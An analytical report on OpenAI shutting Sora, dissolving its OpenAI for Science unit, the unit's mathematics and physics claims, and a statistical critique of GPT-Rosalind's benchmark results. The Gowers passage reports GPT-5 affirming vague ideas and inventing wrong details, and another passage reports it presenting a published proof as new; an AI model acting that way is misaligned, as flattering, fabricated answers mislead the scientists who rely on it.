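Chips mattered more than money in OpenAI's decision to shut down Sora. Heath (2026), in *Why OpenAI killed Sora*, explained that generating video takes an extraordinary amount of computing power, and that OpenAI wanted the chips for Codex and its business products. ThePrint reports that OpenAI moved computing power from Sora to Codex in March. The company also cancelled training runs for new video models, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's Sora burned a million dollars a day*. In a statement reported by 80 Level, OpenAI mentioned focus and growing demand for compute.

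To get those chips, OpenAI gave up a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license more than 200 characters for use in Sora and to invest $1 billion in OpenAI. Both plans ended when OpenAI closed the app, before any money had changed hands. Disney reportedly learned of the closure an hour before the public did.

OpenAI gave little public warning before it closed Sora. Seven weeks before the closure, Simo said on a podcast that Sora was "really nailing creation" and hinted that its video generation would come to ChatGPT. The day before the announcement, OpenAI published an update to Sora's content rules. This is a good reason not to rely heavily on the company's favorable statements about science in April, or on its release of GPT-Rosalind a day before the break-up became public, as evidence of its commitment to science.

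### Whether the same reasoning fits the science unit

Most of the reasons for closing Sora don't apply well to OpenAI for Science. Prism had a team of about ten people. If each of them cost OpenAI a million dollars a year, which is only a guess, the whole team would have cost as much in a year as Sora lost in ten days. Prism worked with text, which takes far less computing power than video. The unit's researchers may have used much more than Prism did, since a model can take hours to work through a hard problem in mathematics or physics, but OpenAI has published no costs for either.

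The break-up also brought few visible savings. OpenAI moved the staff to other teams and planned to rebuild Prism's features inside Codex. The closure of Sora freed chips, but no outlet reported that this change did.

Brockman's technical reason for dropping Sora supports the same conclusion. In Big Technology's *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, he described video generation as a separate branch of technology from the GPT models and said that pursuing both was very hard for OpenAI. Weil's unit did not have this problem, because its scientists worked with GPT-5.4 and Prism also ran on a GPT model. OpenAI could use what the scientists learned about a model's weaknesses in physics directly in the next version of its main product.

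Altman's explanation sounds favourable to science. He said OpenAI needed to concentrate its compute on "automated researchers and companies", according to Boing Boing's *OpenAI pulls plug on Sora after realizing it built a money incinerator*. Weil had been describing something close to an automated researcher since September. Altman may have mainly meant AI that does research on AI, in which case physicists and biologists would still have come second. But it would be strange to drop scientific work as a distraction from building automated researchers.

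One complaint in the Journal's March report does fit the science unit closely. Employees said OpenAI's structure had become confusing; for example, Sora's team belonged to the research division although it ran one of the company's most prominent products. Prism was a smaller case of the same problem, a public application run by a research unit. The break-up moved Prism to a product team and put most of the researchers with other researchers. OpenAI could have chosen this arrangement to make its structure less confusing, whatever it thought about the value of science.

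This supports a more ordinary explanation, that OpenAI was consolidating. Large software companies often fold small teams into a main product, because a small team can do more when it doesn't have to maintain its own accounts, servers and billing. FOMO Daily's *These departures are a signal, not just a staffing update* argues that OpenAI was turning science from a separate workspace into one subject within a shared set of products. FOMO Daily is a blog with no inside sources, but GPT-Rosalind fits its argument. OpenAI offered the model to organisations such as drug companies through ChatGPT, Codex and its developer interface. Simo had told her staff to pursue these business customers.

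OpenAI treated the two science products largely in line with its new priorities. It closed the free application for individual scientists and launched the model for approved businesses. OpenAI may therefore have chosen which kind of scientific work to sell under its own name without concluding that science as a whole was a side quest. Academic mathematicians and physicists, who pay little for software, had more to lose from this than drug companies did.

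However, a manager may merge a team to make it more effective or because nobody senior still wants to defend its budget, and outsiders may not be able to tell which. Sora's researchers also stayed on, to work on simulating the physical world for robotics, so keeping the staff does not prove that OpenAI valued their earlier work. The share of computing power the scientists received after April would be better evidence, as would their freedom to choose their own problems, but OpenAI has not disclosed either.

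The leaks are good evidence of what OpenAI's leaders wanted. Several news organisations obtained Simo's remarks separately, she confirmed the superapp plan in public, and OpenAI then did much of what she had described. After March, Weil's unit, whose customers were mostly academics, would have had a harder time asking for chips or new staff. As a former chief product officer, he would have understood this quickly.

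Simo's remarks do not show why Weil himself decided to leave. She was speaking to the whole company about products, and the published extracts do not mention him. He could have left because the new priorities made his job smaller, because he disagreed with them, or because he had found something he would rather do. The new priorities did not force out every leader of a merged or closed project. OpenAI found new work for the Sora and Prism teams, and it could presumably have found some for Peebles and Weil if they and the company had wanted it.

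## What OpenAI for Science had produced before the break-up

OpenAI might also have lost patience with the unit's results. Between September 2025 and April 2026, Weil and his colleagues published a collection of case studies, launched one product and announced new findings in mathematics, physics and biology. They also had to take back one very public claim.

### The founding aim and Weil's first four examples

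Weil had founded his small team to "prove that AI models are ready to accelerate fundamental science". He was promising a demonstration, which a few convincing examples could provide. He did not say how much faster science should become, or by when. He already gave four examples in his September thread:

- GPT-5 Pro, then OpenAI's strongest public model, had improved a bound in convex optimisation by 50% after 17 minutes of reasoning.
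- GPT-5 had outlined proofs and suggested extensions for a paper on quantum field theory.
- A custom model had designed better versions of the proteins that turn adult cells back into stem cells, in work with the longevity company Retro Biosciences.
- Derya Unutmaz, who studies the immune system at the Jackson Laboratory, had given GPT-5 blood-chemistry data from 150 people with chronic fatigue syndrome and 100 healthy people. He said it did a better job in under five minutes than his team had done in over a month.

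All four predated the unit, so they were reasons for founding it, not its output. The protein work was the most firmly tested. According to OpenAI's *AI as a Scientific Collaborator* (2026), Retro tried a few hundred of the model's designs in human cells, and for some of the proteins about half the designs worked better than the natural version.

The optimisation result concerns gradient descent, a standard way to find the lowest point of a function by repeatedly measuring the slope and taking a step downhill. For smooth, bowl-shaped functions, mathematicians have long known that this works if the step size is below 2/L, where L measures how sharply the slope can change. A 2025 paper examined a new question, which was when each step is sure to lower the function's value by no more than the step before it. The first version of the paper proved that this always holds for step sizes up to 1/L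 and showed that it can fail above 1.75/L, but left the range in between open.

*Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (Bubeck, Coester and colleagues, 2025) describes how Sébastien Bubeck gave GPT-5 Pro that first version and asked for a better condition. The model found a lower bound for one gain and an upper bound for the next, then subtracted one from the other. This showed that the first gain is at least as large as the second for any step size up to 1.5/L. Bubeck checked the proof and found it correct. He thought some experts could have worked out the proof in hours and most in a few days.

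However, a second version of the paper had already proved the best possible answer, 1.75/L. Bubeck chose the paper because he wanted to see whether the model could make an advance that people had just made. He found no sign of a web search in its reasoning, and its proof differed from the human one. GPT-5 Pro closed two-thirds of the gap that the second version had closed completely. Weil didn't mention the second version in his thread, and he called the paper one of Bubeck's, although Bubeck wrote about it as other people's work.

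Weil recruited scientists who had tried the models on their own research. Alex Lupsasca began 2025 using ChatGPT mainly to tidy up prose, and joined OpenAI after GPT-5 Pro reproduced a result about black holes that had taken him months. The unit was only loosely separated from the rest of OpenAI. The mathematician Ernest Ryu spent three evenings guiding ChatGPT to a proof about a well-known optimisation method, then joined the synthetic-data team, where Weil was learning to be a researcher. Outsiders could easily have credited the unit with other teams' work, or other teams with the unit's work.

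### The Erdős claim

The mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that lists more than 1,100 problems posed by Paul Erdős and marks each as open or solved. In October 2025 Mark Sellke, a mathematician at OpenAI and Harvard, and Mehtaab Sawhney of Columbia University asked GPT-5 to search the internet for solutions to every problem marked open.

Sellke announced that GPT-5 had identified ten problems that were "listed as open", according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*. Weil then wrote that it had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems" and that they had "all been open for decades". Sellke had described only how a website listed the problems, but Weil falsely claimed that the problems themselves had been unsolved.

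Bloom called the post "a dramatic misrepresentation". Nusca (2025) reported in *Did OpenAI’s latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* that Bloom explained that "open" on his site meant only that he did not know of a paper with the solution. GPT-5 had found such papers. Demis Hassabis, head of the rival laboratory Google DeepMind, replied, "This is embarrassing." Weil deleted his post, and OpenAI staff who had repeated the claim apologised. The Decoder criticised Bubeck more harshly, who had known what the model did and still used the ambiguous phrase "found solutions".

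Bloom also called the model's literature search "useful and impressive enough" without the exaggeration, and problem 1043, one of the ten, supports his view. The problem concerns the width of certain shapes in the plane. The mathematician Pommerenke had settled it in a 1961 paper, in a side comment between two theorems. Even a published review of that paper missed the comment, which relied on his earlier paper in German. GPT-5 found the comment and translated the German so that Sellke and Sawhney could check the argument.

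But Pommerenke had done the mathematics. Finding a forgotten proof requires recognising that an existing argument answers the question, which anyone can confirm by reading the paper, whereas proving something new requires constructing an argument without knowing whether one exists. The ten finds are good evidence that GPT-5 could recognise the same idea in different words, but no evidence that it could have solved any of the ten problems itself.

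A model can also present a proof from the literature as new. The computer scientists Venkatesan Guruswami and Parikshit Gopalan asked GPT-5 about a type of error-correcting code. After several false arguments, it produced an elegant, correct proof, and they were delighted until they learned that Noga Alon had published the same proof almost three years earlier. When they asked in a fresh conversation whether the question was known, GPT-5 Pro named Alon's paper. Bubeck, Weil and colleagues published this story as "a cautionary tale" about a month after the deleted posts.

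### The November case studies

That story was one of 13 cases in the collection, which OpenAI released on 20 November. Half of the 14 authors were affiliated with OpenAI. The cases fell into four groups: rediscoveries of known results, literature searches, work done jointly with the model, and new results. The new results were all in mathematics or theoretical computer science, and the authors called them "modest in scope but profound in implication".

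One of these settled Erdős problem 848. Sawhney and Sellke were stuck on the last step when GPT-5 suggested an idea. Combined with earlier suggestions from three commenters on Bloom's site, it let them finish the proof. This time the problem had been open, and GPT-5 helped solve it.

In OpenAI's *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), Weil wrote that the cases were "curated illustrations" and "not a systematic sample". They don't show how often GPT-5 succeeded, because that also depends on the number of attempts. The collection would look much the same if 13 scientists had tried GPT-5 and all had something to show, or if 1,000 had tried and only 13 did. Weil later told MIT Technology Review that most of the scientists had approached OpenAI, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI manager Weil*. This probably favoured successes too, since people with good results are more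 likely to volunteer them.

Lupsasca's case suggests how much can be left out when only a success is reported. He asked GPT-5 Pro for the symmetries of an equation describing waves around a rotating black hole. After five minutes, it wrongly answered that there were no interesting ones. He opened a new conversation, gave it the easier version of the equation for flat space, and then repeated the original question. This time it reasoned for 18 minutes and got everything right. Lupsasca knew the first answer was wrong because he had already found the symmetries himself. A physicist who didn't know them might have believed it and stopped. OpenAI's January report mentioned only the 18 minutes and "minimal guidance", leaving out the wrong first answer.

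Timothy Gowers, a mathematician at the Collège de France and Cambridge, contributed the most sober chapter. He had not yet seen a language model make "a decisive contribution" to his research. GPT-5 found references for him, solved small sub-problems in seconds and explained why some of his ideas could not work. But when he offered a vague idea, it tended to respond that the idea was right and make up details that proved wrong on inspection.

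Scientists who had no part in the collection mostly liked it. In Scientific American's *What Does GPT-5 Have to Say about Black Holes, Math Puzzles*, the astrophysicist Ryan Foley said he had never seen a language model do anything so impressive in mathematics. Prithviraj Ammanabrolu, a computer scientist, was also struck by the pace of progress, but he objected that the collection gave too little detail for others to repeat the experiments. It also did not compare GPT-5 with other ways of doing the same work. This is a serious gap for a unit meant to speed up science, because nobody can measure a speed-up without knowing how long the work would otherwise have taken.

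### Oppenheim's objection to a physics paper

Shortly afterwards, OpenAI's leaders promoted a result that turned out worse. The physicist Steve Hsu had published an article in *Physics Letters B* and credited GPT-5 with its main idea. Hsu did not work for Weil's unit, but Brockman and Chen publicised the paper as evidence of what the company's models could do for science.

Hsu examined whether physicists can modify quantum mechanics without contradicting relativity. In a "nonlinear" theory, unlike the standard one, the rule by which a system evolves depends on the system's current state. Entangled particles share a single state even when far apart. If Alice measures one of them, she changes the shared state, and so instantly changes the rule that governs Bob's particle. She could use this to send him a signal faster than light, which relativity forbids. Nicolas Gisin and Joseph Polchinski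 worked this out about 35 years ago.

GPT-5 had proposed a mathematical test to identify nonlinear quantum theories that break relativity. *Nonlinear Quantum Mechanics and Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by Jonathan Oppenheim, a physicist at University College London, showed that the test instead rejects theories in which distant points act on each other directly, whether or not they are nonlinear. The test leaves out entanglement, and it accepts Steven Weinberg's nonlinear theory, which has no such direct action but allows faster-than-light signals.

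The mistake was hard to see. According to The Decoder's *Physicist Steve Hsu publishes research built around a core idea*, Hsu had one model propose ideas and a second check them, and he compared working with AI to collaborating with a "brilliant but unreliable genius". Oppenheim asked three leading models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to review the paper, and none found the flaw without a hint. He had also missed it at first, and the original version of *We are in the era of Science Slop*, a 2025 essay on his blog superposer, called the paper unnecessary but not wrong.

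Hsu replied that the older results had not settled the question, and that the new test did reject one recent nonlinear theory. Oppenheim had already explained that the test would reject that theory anyway, because distant points act on each other directly in it too. Hsu may be right that the question deserves more work, but Weinberg's theory is a clear counterexample to GPT-5's answer. Within about two months, senior people at OpenAI had twice publicised a scientific result that an outside expert then rebutted.

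### Prism

Prism began outside OpenAI as Crixet. Victor Powell left Meta about three years before Prism's launch and spent a year and a half building Crixet. Weil found it on a Reddit forum, had trouble finding out who was behind it, and eventually messaged Powell on Twitter. Weil told the story in Latent Space's *Prism* (2026), a podcast recorded for the launch, where Powell appeared as Prism's product lead.

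Weil argued for such a tool by comparing scientists with software engineers. He said AI had sped up engineers' work partly because companies built it into the programs engineers already used, while scientists were still copying text between ChatGPT and their text editors.

In a live demonstration, Weil and Powell had Prism proofread the introduction to one of Lupsasca's papers, check a claim about black-hole symmetries and write six pages of lecture notes on general relativity. It also turned a photograph of a hand-drawn diagram into almost correct LaTeX. These tasks are useful, but they mostly involve writing up science, and only the symmetry check came close to the discoveries Weil had talked about in September.

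OpenAI set no limit on projects or co-authors in Prism and planned to charge later for stronger AI features. It gave no user numbers at the launch. In a January report, it counted almost 8.4 million messages a week on advanced science and mathematics across all of ChatGPT, from about 1.3 million people, or roughly one in 600 of ChatGPT's users at the time. The number of messages grew 47% during 2025, but Weil's unit existed for only the last four months of that year and had not yet released a product, so it can take little credit for the growth.

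### New results in early 2026

The unit had more to announce that winter, and the checks on its results varied a great deal in strength.

In biology, OpenAI tested its models' work by experiment, so a wrong answer could not pass by being persuasive, as a bad proof can. *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025), which OpenAI published in December under the OpenAI for Science name, reported that GPT-5 had made a procedure for copying DNA 79 times more efficient. In about February, OpenAI connected GPT-5.2 to a robotic laboratory, which ran 36,000 experiments on making proteins without living cells. The model designed the experiments and used the results to design new ones. In *AI for Mathematical and Scientific Discovery*, Weil (2026) told an audience in Los Angeles on 4 March that the model had cut the cost per gram by 40% compared with the best previous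 method.

By January, GPT-5.2 had helped settle four more Erdős problems, numbers 281, 397, 728 and 729. Another AI system, Aristotle, translated its arguments into Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step, and the mathematician Terence Tao confirmed the solutions. Tao said GPT-5.2 Pro had solved one Erdős problem "more or less autonomously". He also warned that many of Erdős's problems had received little attention, and estimated that only one or two per cent of the open ones were easy enough for the AI tools of the time to solve with minimal help. Mathematicians outside OpenAI did much of this work using its model.

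The unit's strongest result was in physics. Gluons are particles that carry the force holding atomic nuclei together. According to textbook arguments, a certain kind of gluon interaction, in which one gluon spins the opposite way from all the others, never happens in the simplest approximation. Andrew Strominger of Harvard suspected that it could happen when the gluons' momenta line up in a special way. He, Lupsasca and two other physicists worked out by hand the cases with up to six gluons and got very long formulas.

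GPT-5.2 Pro shortened these formulas, found a pattern and guessed a formula for any number of gluons. An internal OpenAI model then spent about 12 hours reaching the same formula and proving it, according to OpenAI's *GPT‑5.2 derives a new result in theoretical physics* (2026). The physicists confirmed that the formula agreed with a standard step-by-step method for calculating such interactions and behaved correctly when one gluon's energy became very small. Weil said the model finished while Strominger and two of his colleagues were still on the plane to visit OpenAI. That is hard to reconcile with 12 hours of computing, because a flight from Boston to San Francisco takes about six hours.

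Anthropic (2026) pointed out that the human physicists had chosen the problem and known where to look, and that the model contributed "pattern recognition over structured symbolic output". Anthropic competes with OpenAI and had a motive to play down the result, but OpenAI described the division of work in much the same way. Nathaniel Craig, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Barbara, called the paper "journal-level research" in a comment OpenAI published with it. By 4 March the same physicists had extended the result to gravitons, the hypothetical particles of gravity.

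The checks were weakest for First Proof, a challenge that eleven mathematicians set on 5 February. They published ten problems they had already solved in their own research and gave AI systems about a week to answer them. In the organisers' trials, the models got two right. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said that six of the company's ten answers had a high chance of being correct (Howlett, 2026, *First Proof is AI’s toughest math test yet. The results are mixed*). Outside mathematicians soon found a gap in one of the six, and OpenAI reduced its estimate to at least five.

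The rules barred human mathematical help, but OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes staff suggesting that the model retry promising strategies, asking it to expand proofs after experts had commented, and choosing the best of several attempts. Two weeks later, Weil told his Los Angeles audience that OpenAI's models could "autonomously do five of 10 open research problems". The models had received some help, and the problems were not open, because the organisers had already solved them all. It is also unclear whether Weil's unit did the work, since James Lee, the OpenAI researcher who described the run, worked on reasoning models.

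Outside assessments differed. Scott Armstrong, a mathematician at the Sorbonne, said colleagues were "in shock" at how well AI had done. Mohammed Abouzaid, one of the organisers, thought the correct answers had "the flavor of 19th-century mathematics". In a later round with stricter rules, the best model got six or seven of ten problems basically right, according to Scientific American. OpenAI's February estimate was therefore at worst a little early.

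Weil was more careful about errors than about autonomy. He asked his audience to imagine running a model on all of the roughly 700 Erdős problems still open. He said it might claim to have solved 200, of which perhaps 20 or 30 would be right, and mathematicians would have to look for subtle mistakes in the rest. In this hypothetical case, only 10 to 15% of the claimed solutions would be correct. None of the unit's case studies included a comparable success rate.

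### Weil's revised mission and the unit's record

By January 2026, Weil had publicly lowered his ambitions. He told MIT Technology Review that he didn't think models were ready to make a groundbreaking discovery, and that they didn't need to be. "Our mission is to accelerate science," he said, and this did not require "Einstein-level reimagining of an entire field". He now argued that finding forgotten answers was valuable in itself, because it spared scientists from struggling with problems that had already been solved. OpenAI was also trying to make its models less confident, so that they would offer scientists ideas to consider instead of answers.

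Weil had a good case, since Bloom, Gowers and Tao all found the models useful in this more modest way and none of them worked for OpenAI. But the new mission was harder to test than the one he had announced in September. A few good examples can prove that a model can help a scientist, but to show that science as a whole is moving faster, the unit would have had to compare researchers who used its tools with similar researchers who did not. It published no such comparison.

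OpenAI for Science largely achieved its September aim. By March it could cite a physics formula that experts had verified, a solved Erdős problem and two laboratory results, which is a lot for a small group in its first half-year. It also exaggerated, and the Erdős posts made careful mathematicians less likely to believe its next announcement. Prism's trial was too short. OpenAI announced Prism's closure 80 days after the launch, when many scientists who had started a paper in it would not yet have finished.

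Nobody at OpenAI publicly gave the unit's record as a reason for the break-up. The spokesperson gave only organisational reasons, and Weil didn't assess the unit's work when he left. Companies rarely criticise a departing colleague's results in public, so the results may still have mattered. But the Erdős episode probably wasn't the deciding reason. Two months after it, Weil represented the unit at a White House event on the day OpenAI announced an agreement with the US Department of Energy, and the company launched Prism the following month.

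The unit's successes may have done more than its mistakes to weaken the case for keeping it separate. Apart from the early protein work, most of its best results came from general-purpose models that other teams at OpenAI had trained. If Weil aimed to prove that such models were ready for science, an executive could reasonably have decided by April that he had succeeded.

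## How well GPT-Rosalind did in tests

OpenAI built GPT-Rosalind for one field of science, so its scores are one way to judge whether a specialised model could do something that the company's general-purpose models could not. At launch, it barely could. By June there was better evidence that it could, though OpenAI had written the tests itself.

### Training and access

Yunyun Wang told reporters that OpenAI had taken a language model and trained it on 50 of the most common biology workflows and on how to use the main public databases, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI starts offering a biology-tuned LLM* (2026). A workflow is a routine series of steps, such as reviewing the literature on a gene, working out what its sequence does and planning an experiment.

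Wang wanted the model to help with two problems. Decades of genome sequencing and protein chemistry have produced more data than one researcher can take in, and biology has split into many specialised fields with their own jargon. For example, a geneticist whose gene turns out to be active in brain cells may have to make sense of a huge literature on neurobiology. After further training, the model could suggest which biological pathways were probably involved and rank possible drug targets. OpenAI also tuned it to be sceptical so that it would be less overconfident and invent fewer facts, according to heise online's *OpenAI introduces GPT-Rosalind*.

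Customers could do some of this without GPT-Rosalind. On the same day, OpenAI released a free plugin for Codex that connects its ordinary models to more than 50 biological databases and tools. In June, Joy Jiao told Buntz (2026), in *OpenAI research and product leads detail GPT-Rosalind capabilities and benchmarks*, that GPT-Rosalind added deeper knowledge of biochemistry, but that "the workflows will run well with GPT-5.5", OpenAI's general model at the time.

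OpenAI restricted access because of the risk of misuse. An international group of more than 100 scientists had already called for tighter controls on the biological data used to train AI, as Axios noted. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-5.5 System Card* (2026), a safety document for the updated June model, gives a more specific reason. OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind to answer some advanced biology questions that it trained GPT-5.5 to refuse. GPT-Rosalind should still refuse to help anyone make a biological weapon, but OpenAI does not run automated monitors that block its unsafe answers in real time. It relies mainly on vetting customers beforehand and looking for signs of misuse afterwards. The same reasoning probably applied to the April version.

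The restrictions on GPT-Rosalind are poor evidence that it was far more capable than the public models. OpenAI rated GPT-5.5, which any paying customer could use, at the same "High" level of biological risk. In one safety test, the models had to identify which of five very similar proteins would bind to a target. OpenAI's threshold for concern was a 50% success rate, and GPT-Rosalind reached about 3% with four attempts at each problem. OpenAI wrote that GPT-Rosalind matched or beat GPT-5.5 on all but one of six safety tests, but in the published figures it trailed on three, two of them by less than a percentage point.

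OpenAI gradually gave more organisations access to GPT-Rosalind. On 29 May, OpenAI's *Strengthening societal resilience with Rosalind Biodefense* announced access for selected American and allied government teams working on public health and biodefence. OpenAI opened applications to organisations worldwide in June, and in September it ended the preview and announced prices.

### Who built GPT-Rosalind

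The press credited Weil's unit with the model, but OpenAI named only its life-sciences team. Jiao and Wang, that team's research and product leads, still had the same titles when Buntz interviewed them in June, seven weeks after the break-up. They and 12 others at OpenAI co-wrote a paper on one of the tests used for the June version.

OpenAI did not say in its announcements where this team sat in the company. It may have been part of Weil's unit, which had put its name to a laboratory study in biology in December. It may also have been a separate group that worked with the unit, since it had its own research and product leads and business customers. Buntz mentioned OpenAI for Science and GPT-Rosalind in consecutive sentences but did not credit the unit with the model. Either way, the people who spoke for GPT-Rosalind stayed at OpenAI, and the press had little basis for treating the model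 as Weil's parting achievement.

### Four questions on BixBench

BixBench tests whether a model can analyse biological data. It supplies data from real studies, and the model has to explore the files, write and run code, and answer questions about the results. OpenAI's launch chart, as reproduced in The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-Rosalind, a reasoning model built for life sciences research*, gave these scores for the share of questions each model got right on the first attempt:

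| Model | BixBench score | Gap to GPT-Rosalind |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Rosalind | 0.751 | – |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.732 | 0.019 |
| Grok 4.2 | 0.728 | 0.023 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.698 | 0.053 |
| GPT-5 | 0.611 | 0.140 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.550 | 0.201 |

The Decoder's article attached two of these figures to the wrong models, but its caption for the chart had them right.

OpenAI did not say how many questions it used. *Bioinfoysis Technical Report* (2026) describes a version with 205 questions drawn from 61 research scenarios, and *CoRefine* (2026) used the same number in February, two months before the launch. OpenAI probably used 205 as well, in which case GPT-Rosalind would have answered 154 correctly and GPT-5.4 150, a lead of four questions for the specialised model.

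A score on 205 questions is an estimate of how well a model would do on all questions of that kind, and another set would give a slightly different result. The usual measure of this uncertainty is the standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), where p is the share of right answers and n is the number of questions. It is √(0.751 × 0.249 / 205), or about 0.030, for GPT-Rosalind and about 0.031 for GPT-5.4.

If the two models had answered different questions, the standard error of the gap between them would be √(0.030² + 0.031²), or about 0.043. The actual gap was 0.019, less than half of that, so two equally good models would often differ by this much.

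But both models answered the same questions, so neither had an easier set. This makes the comparison more precise, because only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong can separate them. If there were 20 of these, and GPT-Rosalind got 12 right and GPT-5.4 got 8, a split at least that uneven would happen by chance about half the time even if the models were equally good.

The best case for OpenAI would be if the models disagreed on only four questions and GPT-Rosalind got all four right. Even then, four coin tosses all land the same way one time in eight. Researchers usually want odds of one in twenty or less before they rule out chance, so no pattern of answers that gives these two totals would meet that standard.

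This calculation assumes that OpenAI ran each model once. It may have averaged several runs, since Grok's 0.728 doesn't match any whole number of right answers out of 205. Averaging would reduce the random variation in a model's answers, but the score would still depend on which questions the test happens to contain. The questions also come in groups of about three per scenario, so one mistake about a dataset can make several answers wrong. The real uncertainty is probably larger than the formula gives.

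BixBench also had mistakes. *Speak to a Protein* (2025) mentions "substantial benchmark noise" in the original version, and a group of experts later made a corrected set of 50 tasks by rewriting or removing ambiguous questions and fixing wrong official answers. A handful of such mistakes could easily produce or hide a four-question difference.

GPT-Rosalind soon lost its lead. At launch, OpenAI described it as having "leading performance among models with published scores" on BixBench. Seven days later, on 23 April, OpenAI used the same words for its new general model in *Introducing GPT-5.5* (2026). After that, a customer who only wanted the highest BixBench score had no reason to go through the vetting for GPT-Rosalind.

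### Six of eleven tasks on LABBench2

*LABBench2* (Laurent, Bou and colleagues, 2026) covers more of a biologist's work. It has more than 1,900 tasks in 11 families, including searching papers and patents, reading figures, finding errors in laboratory instructions and handling DNA sequences. Models tested on it scored 26 to 46 percentage points lower than on the earlier version, partly because they had to write their own answers and often find the relevant document themselves.

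GPT-Rosalind beat GPT-5.4 on six of the 11 families, the narrowest possible majority. If both models had an equal chance of winning each family, GPT-Rosalind would win six or more half the time. The count also doesn't show how large each win or loss was.

OpenAI said the most notable improvement was on CloningQA, a test of molecular cloning. Molecular cloning means inserting a piece of DNA into a carrier, usually so that cells will copy it. A model has to choose or design the DNA and enzymes, write out every step and put its plan in a format that a program can read. The program then simulates the cloning to see whether it would work, so a model can't pass by sounding convincing. The test is much closer to real laboratory work than a multiple-choice quiz is.

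CloningQA has only 14 tasks, so each is worth about seven percentage points of the score. For a model that gets half of them right, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 14), or about 13 points. With so few tasks, an improvement would have to be very large to be distinguishable from luck.

Tools also make a big difference to these results. Laurent and colleagues found that web search and the ability to run code brought different models' scores much closer together on the cloning and sequence tasks, and called tool use a "great equalizer". The models still did badly when they had to fetch sequences or records from specialised databases, which is the skill Wang said OpenAI had trained into GPT-Rosalind. The benchmark's separate set of 86 database questions would have tested that training more directly than the cloning tasks.

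### The best of ten attempts at Dyno's test

The most impressive launch result came from a test with Dyno Therapeutics, a company that uses AI to design gene therapies. Dyno supplied unpublished RNA sequences, so the model could not have seen the answers in training. GPT-Rosalind had to predict how well some sequences would work and generate new ones. OpenAI compared the model's results with 57 scores from human experts. The best of its ten submissions ranked above the 95th percentile on prediction and at about the 84th on generation.

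Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, published nine days before GPT-Rosalind came out, also reports results from a Dyno test with unpublished sequences and 57 human participants. It was probably the same test. *Dyno Therapeutics*, an online summary of Anthropic's results, explains how it works. Participants receive a small set of laboratory measurements, build a model of how sequence affects function, and use it to predict the function of other sequences. The prediction score measures how closely their ranking matches the true ranking. They then design new sequences, and the design score is the true function of the best one they propose.

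With 57 human scores, the 95th percentile means that at most about three people did better than the model, and the 84th percentile means that about nine did. Since 2018, Dyno had given the test to people from "the leading edge" of the American job market for machine learning in biology, so these were strong competitors, although the earliest had older software.

But the humans probably had one attempt each, while OpenAI reported the best of ten. Taking the best of several attempts raises the result even if none of them is unusual. If you picked ten of the human scores at random and kept the highest, it would be at about the 91st percentile on average. This is because each score is equally likely to fall anywhere between the 0th and 100th percentile, and the expected highest of n independent picks is n/(n + 1), or 10/11 for ten picks.

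The best of ten random experts would also beat the 95th percentile about 40% of the time, because the chance that all ten fall below it is 0.95^10, or about 60%. The generation result looks weaker still. GPT-Rosalind's best of ten submissions reached the 84th percentile, which the best of ten random experts would beat about 83% of the time.

GPT-Rosalind may still have been better than a typical expert. The calculation assumes that its ten submissions were independent and varied as much as the scores of different people, but ten attempts by one model are probably more alike. If they were nearly identical, choosing the best would have raised the result very little, and the model's ordinary performance would have been close to the published percentiles. The other nine scores would settle the question, but OpenAI did not publish them.

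OpenAI did not explain how it chose the best of the ten submissions. If the model or a scientist chose it before seeing the true answers, a drug company could do the same, so the result would be a fair guide to what it would get. If OpenAI scored all ten against the true answers and kept the highest, the prediction result would overstate what a company would get, because a company making real predictions doesn't know the answers yet. This is less of a problem for generation, because a laboratory can make ten designs, test them all and keep the one that works best.

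Anthropic instead reported Claude Mythos Preview's mean performance, which was above the 75th percentile of the human participants on both tasks and above the 90th on prediction, though the model did not beat the top human on either. An average above the 90th percentile may well be a better result than OpenAI's, even though Anthropic's numbers look lower. Heise online made the difference harder to see by reporting that GPT-Rosalind's "top 10 predictions" had ranked in the 95th percentile, which suggests ten excellent answers, when OpenAI had claimed only one.

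### The June update and OpenAI's own tests

On 3 June OpenAI released a version of GPT-Rosalind trained from GPT-5.5 with additional life-sciences data. This allowed a cleaner comparison than in April, when OpenAI had not named the starting model. Any difference between GPT-5.5 and the new GPT-Rosalind should come mostly from the extra training. OpenAI compared them on tests it had designed with outside experts:

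| Test | What the model has to do | GPT-Rosalind | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedChemBench | Analyse and improve possible drug molecules | 27.5% | 25.1% |
| GeneBench | Carry out long analyses of genetic and other biological data | 21.6% | 20.4% |
| LabWorkBench | Predict how changes to a laboratory procedure affect the result | 63.2% | 55.8% |
| LifeSciBench, as reported on 3 June | Answer realistic research requests | 63.4% | 58.8% |
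| LifeSciBench, as reported on 17 June | Same, share of tasks passed | 36.1% | 25.7% |

The 2.4-point gap on MedChemBench is hard to judge because OpenAI did not give the number of questions in the system card. If the two models had answered separate sets, each set would need about 2,700 questions for the gap to equal two standard errors. They presumably answered the same questions, so fewer might be enough. OpenAI's *Introducing new capabilities to GPT-Rosalind* called the result "industry-leading", but the model failed on almost three-quarters of the questions.

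GPT-Rosalind's gain on GeneBench was even smaller. *GeneBench-Pro*, a paper on the revised version of the test, implies that the original had 103 problems, so the gap was about one problem. OpenAI's product page, *GPT-Rosalind*, advertises a 53.7% increase in "performance per token". Tokens are the fragments of text that a model reads and writes. GPT-Rosalind's score was about 6% higher in relative terms, and it used 31% fewer tokens. Dividing 1.06 by 0.69 gives about 1.54, which explains the advertised figure. Using fewer tokens saves customers money, but it does not make the answers much more accurate.

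The results of the laboratory tests were more encouraging. GPT-Rosalind gained more than seven points on LabWorkBench. It also gained about nine points on a test in the system card, in which scientists had added mistakes to 52 of their own procedures and asked what went wrong. It did slightly worse than GPT-5.5 on a similar test with published procedures, and on a test of virology, which OpenAI had not specifically trained it in. The extra training seems to have helped with some kinds of laboratory work and not others.

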